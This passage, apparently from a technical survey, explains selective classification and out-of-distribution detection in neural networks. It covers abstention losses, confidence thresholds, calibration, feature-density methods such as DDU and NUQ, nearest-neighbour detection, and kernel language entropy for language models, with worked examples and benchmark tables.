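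Dividing the three class outputs by their sum recovers the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. So with enough data and a flexible enough network, the extra class adds nothing to what an ordinary network learns from cross-entropy. Abstaining whenever the ordinary network's top probability is below 0.8 would give the same decisions.

Real networks can represent only some functions, and Mao and colleagues proved guarantees for such limited families. Their bounds compare the trained classifier with the best one in the chosen family, whereas the SVM theorems used the best of all possible functions. The bounds include a correction called the minimizability gap, which is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single function in the family can reach and the average of the lowest losses the family can reach at each input separately. The gap is zero for the family of all functions, but it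 can be large for a small family, which makes the bound weak.

Their theory covers a range of losses between cross-entropy and the mean absolute error, and in their experiments the best of the existing losses varied with the data set. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats both these losses and deferral, in which the classifier hands an input to one of several experts.

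### Training the rejector second

Mao, Mohri and Zhong also extended the separate rejector r(x) to many classes. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* gives an example in which this design does better than treating abstention as an extra class. The inputs fill a disc, and a straight line cuts off a part where two labels are equally likely. In the rest of the disc, a second line separates the labels. A linear classifier and a linear rejector solve the problem exactly. In the extra-class design with linear scores, the abstention score must exceed both label scores, so the rejection region is a wedge or a band instead of one side of a line. Any design with a separate rejector can be rewritten with an extra class by setting the abstention score to the highest class score minus r(x), but that score is no longer linear. The example matters less for a deep network, which can learn features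 that give the rejection region the right shape.

For both designs, the researchers compared training everything at once with training in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, usually with cross-entropy, and fix it.
2. Train only the rejector, for the given d.

The second stage takes little compute, so a user can repeat it for a new d without retraining the network, which may have taken days. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues showed that the extra-class version of cross-entropy can miss a perfect solution even when the family contains one. Mao and colleagues proved that their two-stage losses do not have this flaw.

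They tested the losses on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have ten and a hundred classes, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. The two-stage versions of both designs consistently outperformed the existing extra-class losses, while training the classifier and the separate rejector together only matched them. This weakens the argument of Fumera and Roli, and later of Cortes and colleagues, that the classifier itself should take account of d during training, because the best results came from a classifier that had never been trained to abstain.

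### A threshold on the top class probability

If the classifier can come first, a threshold on its output is an even simpler rejector. A network with n classes turns its scores s₁, …, sₙ into probabilities with the softmax formula,

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ).

Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv proposed in 2017 to accept an input only if the network's largest class probability is above a threshold. This is a plug-in version of Chow's rule and works with any trained network. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls it the traditional baseline for selective prediction. Chow's threshold is 1 − d, where d is the cost of abstaining, but it can be wrong for deep networks because they are often overconfident. The user can instead set the threshold on held-out data for a given cost or coverage.

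The same two researchers then built SelectiveNet, published in 2019, which learns what to reject. It has an output for the label, a selection output g(x) between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary output like RISAN's. Training minimises

(average of g × loss) / (average of g) + λ max(0, c − average of g)²,

where c is the target coverage, and combines this with the auxiliary output's loss on all the examples. The first term ignores the inputs that the network chooses not to label, and the second prevents it from rejecting more than its quota.

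Deep Gamblers, also from 2019 and by Liu and colleagues, bases its loss on betting. The network divides a stake of 1 among the classes and a reserve, p₀. A bet on the correct class pays o times its stake and the reserve is returned, so the loss is −log(o p_y + p₀), where p_y is the stake on the correct class. With o = 2, the ideal network puts everything in reserve if no class has a probability above 1/2. Otherwise it reserves twice the probability that the top class is wrong, which is 0.6 when the top class has probability 0.7 and 0.2 when it has probability 0.9. The user rejects the inputs with the largest reserves.

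For inputs with a majority class, this ranks inputs in the same order as the top class probability. SelectiveNet's ideal solution is similar, because accepting the inputs with the highest top probabilities gives the lowest error rate at coverage c. If a trained rejector does better than a threshold, then either real networks estimate these probabilities poorly or the new loss produces a better classifier.

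In 2022, researchers tested these two explanations by taking networks trained with a selection output or an extra abstention output, ignoring that output, and ranking inputs by the classifier's scores instead. This gave lower errors than the learned output did, at every coverage and on every data set they tried, with no additional computation. Adding a training term that rewards confident predictions lowered the errors further. The networks had outperformed ordinary ones with a threshold because their training produced better classifiers, not because they had learned better rejectors.

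Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, found another way to decide when to abstain, which requires no change to the network or its loss. They saved copies of the network during training and rejected inputs on which the later copies still disagreed with the fully trained network's label. The results matched the state of the art on standard benchmarks. Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's disbelief index, the method relies on disagreement among plausible classifiers, but it takes them all from a single training run. It requires storing the copies and running each new input through them.

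### What limits a threshold

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study why some networks abstain better than others. They compare a classifier with an oracle that accepts all of the classifier's correct predictions before any of its wrong ones. If the classifier is 84% accurate without rejection, the oracle makes no errors at any coverage up to 84%. They call the difference in accuracy between the two the selective classification gap, and attribute it to label noise, a suboptimal classifier, a poor ranking of the inputs, a limited sample, and flaws such as incomplete training or a change in the data.

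No method can close the whole gap. In the running example of two normal distributions, Chow's rule with d = 0.2 labels 66.6% of inputs and mislabels 6.8% of those. The best classifier without rejection is 84.1% accurate, so the oracle would make no errors at this coverage. The ranking is perfect, so the whole 6.8-point gap comes from the overlap between the classes. The gap also cannot be divided into separate shares for the five sources. For example, a poor ranking makes the classifier accept more ambiguous inputs, which also raises the noise term.

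Rabanser and Papernot's main argument concerns calibration, which adjusts a network's probabilities so that, for instance, 80% of the predictions made with probability 0.8 are correct. An adjustment that preserves the order of the inputs does not change the errors at any coverage. Such an adjustment therefore matters to a user who sets the threshold from d, but not to one who sets it by coverage.

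The most common adjustment, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant T before the softmax. With two classes it preserves the order. With three or more it can change it:

| Input | Scores | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.8, −9 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The network would reject A first at T = 1 and B first at T = 2. Such adjustments matter a lot for a few networks. For example, the top probability from the image classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL is a poor guide to which of its predictions are wrong, and a simple correction to its scores after training fixes this.

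For most networks the effect is small. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. They measured the gap averaged over all coverages for four methods:

| Method | Calibration | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the top probability | baseline | baseline |
| Temperature scaling | clearly better | almost unchanged |
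| Self-adaptive training, which revises doubtful labels during training | slightly better | slightly smaller |
| Averaging five networks trained from different starting points | better | smallest |

The experiment used the plain threshold as its baseline because a large study by Jaeger and colleagues in 2023 had found it hard to beat. Larger networks also had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. The four methods did not include SelectiveNet or Deep Gamblers, so the experiment does not repeat the 2022 comparison. As in that comparison, though, the largest improvement came from better predictions, here made by averaging five networks, rather than from a separate output that decides when to abstain. Averaging takes about five times as much computation for both training and prediction.

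Most of the evidence comes from images. Mao and colleagues cite language models' made-up answers as a reason to study abstention, but they tested their losses on images. Rabanser and Papernot ran only a preliminary test on language models and left open-ended answers to future work. A threshold on the top class probability does not carry over directly to open-ended answers, because there is no fixed list of classes and many different sentences can be equally correct.

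Differences between the training and test data hurt thresholds more than poor calibration does. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with increasingly severe artificial damage, and on tissue samples from a hospital not represented in the training data. The more the inputs differed from the training data, the further accuracy fell below the oracle's at a given coverage, because the networks were confident about many inputs they got wrong. Rabanser and Papernot recommend combining abstention with a separate check for such differences.

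## Density estimates on deep network features

Like Chow's rule at x = 6 in the running example, a threshold on a network's top class probability can accept an input that resembles none of the classes. A density estimate would catch such an input, but raw images have too many dimensions for this, since even a 32 by 32 pixel color photograph has 3,072. In a trained network, the last layer before the class scores turns each image into a shorter list of features, 512 or 640 in networks common for such small photographs, and training pulls the features of images in the same class together. Estimating the density of these compact clusters takes far less data than it would for raw images, so researchers began to fit densities to the features instead.

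### One normal distribution per class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a normal distribution to the features of each class, with a separate mean μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. An input with features z gets the score

M(x) = max_c [ −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) ].

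The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean, where distance is measured relative to the spread of the features in each direction. The classifier abstains when the score is low.

Their justification is that normal distributions with a shared covariance produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. In the running example, the two normal distributions give η(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). But a softmax that fits well does not show that the clusters are normal, because multiplying both class densities by the same function of x leaves η unchanged.

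The experiment used a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with the SVHN house numbers as outliers. The table gives the share of house numbers rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a random outlier gets a lower score than a random ordinary image, so 50% is chance.

| Score | House numbers rejected | AUROC |
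|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| Distance to the nearest class mean | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| The same, after nudging each image to raise its score | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| The same, combining several layers, no nudging | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Both additions | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The density alone helped, but the two additions produced most of the gain. Their settings need tuning, which is hard without knowing what the outliers will look like. Lee and colleagues reported that tuning on training images alone works nearly as well.

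### When unfamiliar inputs land on familiar features

A density estimate on a network's features can only detect differences between inputs that the network has kept. In the earlier example with two input features, the first alone separates the classes, so a network can drop the second and still label every training example correctly. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 100) then have identical network features, and no density estimate on those features can tell them apart.

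van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied this failure, known as feature collapse, in networks that end in a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a kernel model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Part of its training objective penalises the log determinant of the matrix of kernel values between training examples. That determinant shrinks as the features crowd together, so training actively encourages collapse.

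One such model labelled 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its AUROC for distinguishing them from images of house numbers was 49.8%, no better than chance. With a constraint against collapse, the AUROC was 95.9%. A second model's AUROC improved from 87.6% to 95.8%. The constrained and unconstrained versions used different network designs, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. High accuracy does not rule out collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows two small networks that both reach about 99% accuracy on the same task, one with collapsed features and one without.

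The constraint requires distances between features to stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs:

K_L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖z₁ − z₂‖ ≤ K_U ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

According to *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the lower limit prevents collapse and the upper limit stops the features from reacting to meaningless pixel noise. Researchers enforce these limits with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch a distance. If a layer multiplies distances by at most 0.9, the layer and its residual connection together change a distance by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9.

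The guarantee is weak for a deep network, since ten such layers could still shrink a distance by a factor of 10¹⁰. It also cannot hold for every pair of images when the network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 640 features, because no continuous function can keep all the images apart. The constraint is therefore best judged by its results. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still uses it to prevent collapse in a new kind of deep kernel model.

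*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) combined the constraint with a simpler version of Lee and colleagues' method. After training, DDU fits one normal distribution per class, each with its own covariance, without nudging inputs or combining layers. It uses the total density to detect unfamiliar inputs and the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal, to detect ambiguous ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC against house numbers was 97.9%, compared with 94.4% for softmax entropy and 97.7% for an average of five networks. On ImageNet-O, which contains photographs from classes outside the ImageNet collection, DDU reached only 59.4%, although softmax entropy was at chance.

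These methods score density and class probability separately because one model rarely estimates both well. Normal distributions fitted to the features can describe the density well and still give poor class probabilities, while the softmax layer learns the class probabilities directly.

### How NUQ scores an input

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, replaced the normal distributions with kernel estimates and derived one score for both kinds of doubt. Their method, NUQ, works on the features of a trained network:

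1. Store the features and label of every training example.
2. For a new input, find the nearest stored features and weight each one by a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth h.
3. Estimate the probability of each class as its share of the total weight. With two classes, this is the η̂ of the kernel plug-in rule.
4. Estimate the density p̂(x) from the total weight, or from one normal distribution per class.
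5. Add an ambiguity term and an unfamiliarity term.

For two classes the score is

U(x) = min(η̂, 1 − η̂) + 2√(2/π) τ̂, with τ̂² = C η̂(1 − η̂) / (N p̂(x)).

Here N is the number of training examples and C is the integral of the squared kernel. The first term estimates the error rate of the best possible classifier at x. The second comes from a standard bound of 2|η̂ − η| on the extra error of a classifier based on η̂. With enough data near x, η̂ − η is approximately normal with standard deviation τ, so its average absolute value is √(2/π) τ, or about 0.8τ. Few neighbours or noisy labels therefore raise the score.

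For a given rejection cost d, the rule is slightly different. The classifier returns a label only if min(η̂, 1 − η̂) + qτ̂ is at most d, where q is 1.645 at a 95% confidence level. With d = 0.2 and η̂ = 0.9, it labels the input if τ̂ is 0.05, because 0.1 + 0.082 is below 0.2, but abstains if τ̂ is 0.1. The plain plug-in rule would label the input in both cases.

They proved that the expected cost at any input with a positive density approaches that of Chow's rule as the data grow, provided h shrinks slowly enough. In a simulation, NUQ did better than the plug-in rule where data were sparse. Where the labels had no noise, the plug-in rule did better because NUQ kept abstaining for longer.

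### NUQ on six points

The six points used for kernel density estimation (positive at 0.5, 1 and 2, negative at −2, −1 and 0, with h = 0.5) show how the terms behave:

| x | η̂ | Density | Ambiguity term | Unfamiliarity term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
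| 8 | 1.000 | 7 × 10⁻³³ | 0.000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The score is high at 0.25, where the classes overlap, and very high at 8. But at 6 it is almost the same as at 2, a training example. If the classifier abstains when the score exceeds 0.2, it labels 6 and everything up to about 6.5, whereas a density threshold of 0.01 rejected everything beyond 3.14.

The cause is the factor η̂(1 − η̂). At 6, nearly all of the tiny kernel weight comes from the positive example at 2, so the labels appear to have no noise, and this factor shrinks even faster than the density. With a Gaussian kernel, the unfamiliarity term becomes large far from the data only if the squared distance to the nearest example of a different class is less than about twice the squared distance to the nearest example overall. This condition fails at 6, where the squared distance is 36 and the limit is about 32, and holds at 8, where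 they are 64 and 72. The normal approximation behind the formula assumes plenty of data near x, so it offers no guarantee at these points.

The formula still works on images, probably because an unfamiliar photograph is often about equally far from several classes. But as published, the algorithm gives a score of zero whenever all the neighbours it uses belong to one class, however far away they are. The software presumably handles this case differently, since the benchmark results would otherwise be hard to explain.

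### Benchmark results

Kotelevskii and colleagues ranked images by the unfamiliarity term and measured the AUROC, in percent, for ResNet-50 networks:

| Training images | Outliers | Top class probability | Five networks averaged | DDU | NUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 79.7 | 82.9 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 81.5 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| ImageNet | New classes (ImageNet-O) | 28.2 | 51.9 | 74.1 | 82.4 |
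| ImageNet | Drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 80.4 | 84.4 | 80.1 | 99.5 |

On CIFAR-100, NUQ and DDU are practically the same method, because NUQ, like DDU, modeled the density with one normal distribution per class. With a kernel density, NUQ's AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from house numbers was only 84.4%. The kernel density did better on ImageNet, and Kotelevskii and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet clusters are too irregular for normal distributions. They seem to have chosen the density estimate by comparing results on the test outliers, which makes the results optimistic.

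The comparison with DDU on ImageNet is also uncertain. Mukhoti and colleagues report 59.4% for DDU on ImageNet-O with the same type of network, not 74.1%. The difference between these two figures is larger than NUQ's lead over DDU.

The method adds little computing time. On ImageNet, it added 28 minutes to 49 hours of training and 21 seconds to the 225 seconds needed to process the test set.

The theory covers only part of what the benchmarks test. The derivation assumes that an input's class probabilities are the same in training and in use, and that only the mix of inputs changes. This can hold for ImageNet-R, where a drawing of a dog is still labeled a dog, but it fails for ImageNet-O, where none of the available labels is correct.

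### Neighbours and spheres

The distance to a neighbour is an even simpler measure of density. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scaled every feature vector to length 1 and rejected an input if its k-th nearest training example was too far away, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. If that example is at distance r, the density is roughly k divided by the product of the number of training examples and the volume of a ball of radius r, so rejecting inputs with a large r rejects those with a low estimated density.

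They applied a statistical test to the features and found that the classes did not follow normal distributions. The table shows the share of outliers accepted, averaged over several outlier sets, when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images:

| Training images | Top class probability | Distance to class means | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | 67.0% | 87.4% | 54.7% |

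On ImageNet, the distance to the class means did much worse than the top class probability. The neighbour score varied widely by type of image, accepting 11% of texture images but 78% of images of places. The top class probability accepted 74% of the images of places.

Supervised contrastive learning, which trains the network to give images of the same class similar features, lowered the share of outliers that the neighbour score accepted to 11.1% on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on ImageNet. Scaling the feature vectors to the same length mattered just as much. Without it, ordinary images tended to have longer feature vectors than outliers and could therefore lie further from one another, and the share of outliers accepted was 61 percentage points higher.

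Sun and colleagues also ran a one-class SVM on the same CIFAR-10 features. Its AUROC was 65.2%, compared with 97.9% for nearest neighbours. The SVM probably did worse because it learns one boundary around all ten classes and its score does not follow the density inside that boundary.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, instead trained the features specifically for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. Their method, Deep SVDD, is the neural version of Tax and Duin's enclosing sphere. It trains a network to map ordinary examples as close as possible to a fixed centre, then rejects inputs that land far from it. Feature collapse is a danger here too, because a network that maps every input to the centre minimises the distance but rejects nothing. To make that solution harder to reach, Ruff and colleagues fix the centre in advance and remove the constant terms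 from the network's layers. But the objective still doesn't require unfamiliar inputs to land away from the centre.

### Detecting outliers is not detecting errors

The classifier's loss depends on its errors, not on how unusual its inputs are. Suppose that 900 ordinary photographs and 100 drawings arrive, and the network mislabels 45 photographs and 15 drawings. If each error adds 1 to the loss and each rejection adds d = 0.2, labelling everything gives a loss of 60. A perfect detector of drawings rejects all 100, which raises the loss to 45 + 20 = 65. A detector with an AUROC of 99.5% on ImageNet-R may therefore reject many inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

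This is the main criticism in Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, the study behind Rabanser and Papernot's choice of baseline. Jaeger and colleagues proposed to judge every score by the error rate on the inputs it accepts, averaged over all thresholds. For a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, their figures convert to these percentages:

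| Test images | Top class probability | Distance to class means |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Damaged, for example by noise | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen kinds within a known category | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The density score was better on only two of the three sets of new classes, and it more than doubled the error rate on unseen kinds of known categories. Across six training sets, no method they tested beat the top class probability over the whole range of conditions. They also found that 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of a confident network's probabilities to exactly 1, so those probabilities can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10 this raised the transformer's average error rate from 0.10% to 0.35%, so a simple threshold on the top class probability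 may have looked worse than it is in earlier studies.

The study used distance to class means as its only density score and did not test DDU or nearest neighbours. Kotelevskii and colleagues did test how well NUQ rejects errors, using three text classification tasks. With larger training sets, it was about as good as the top class probability or slightly better. Its advantage was clearest in classifying the sentiment of film reviews, when the network was trained on less than 1.5% of the training data.

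Mukhoti and colleagues had already partly answered this criticism, since they never used the density to find errors among familiar inputs. Much like the early rules for machine diagnosis, DDU checks the density first and uses the softmax entropy only for inputs that pass. They also proved that if several trained networks disagree more about an unfamiliar input than about an ambiguous one, some of them can be more confident about the unfamiliar input, so a single network's entropy is unreliable for unfamiliar inputs.

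Their experiment on choosing which digits to label supports scoring the two kinds of doubt separately. The pool contained 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. A network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labels when density was used to select the digits. With softmax entropy, accuracy peaked at 50% because the method kept selecting ambiguous digits. A user with two scores still needs two thresholds or a rule for combining the scores, such as the one by Franc and colleagues.

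*Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) multiplies the network's class scores by a rescaled feature density before applying the exponential function. With scores of 4, 1 and 0, a rescaled density of 1 gives the top class a probability of 0.94. At 0.25 the probability drops to 0.54, and at 0 all three classes get 1/3. One threshold on the top probability can then reject both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, although the rescaling determines how much each kind of uncertainty affects the decision.

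The software library *probly* (2026) includes DDU alongside DUQ, an earlier method that measures the kernel distance between an input's features and the centre of each class. Mukhoti and colleagues criticised DUQ because an ambiguous input halfway between two centres looks as far from them as an unfamiliar one.

### Language models

Language models that give open-ended answers need a different score from the top class probability. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) applies a kernel to the answers instead of the inputs. The model answers the same question N times, and a kernel measures how similar each pair of answers is in meaning. The kernel values form an N × N matrix, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. The uncertainty is the von Neumann entropy of this matrix,

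−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ,

where the λᵢ are its eigenvalues and a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. For four answers:

| Four sampled answers | Eigenvalues | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All mean the same | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two pairs, each with its own meaning | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 |
| Each pair has similarity 0.5 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.07 |
| All unrelated | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 |

The third row shows the kernel's advantage over sorting answers into groups with the same meaning. If no two of the four answers had exactly the same meaning, grouping would treat them as unrelated and give an entropy of 1.39, while the kernel takes partial similarity into account. A system can abstain when the entropy exceeds a threshold chosen on questions with known answers.

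The score measures disagreement among the model's answers, not how familiar the question is. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is 0 and the system would return that answer. Scoring a question also requires generating several answers and comparing every pair, whereas a density estimate on network features needs only one pass through the network.
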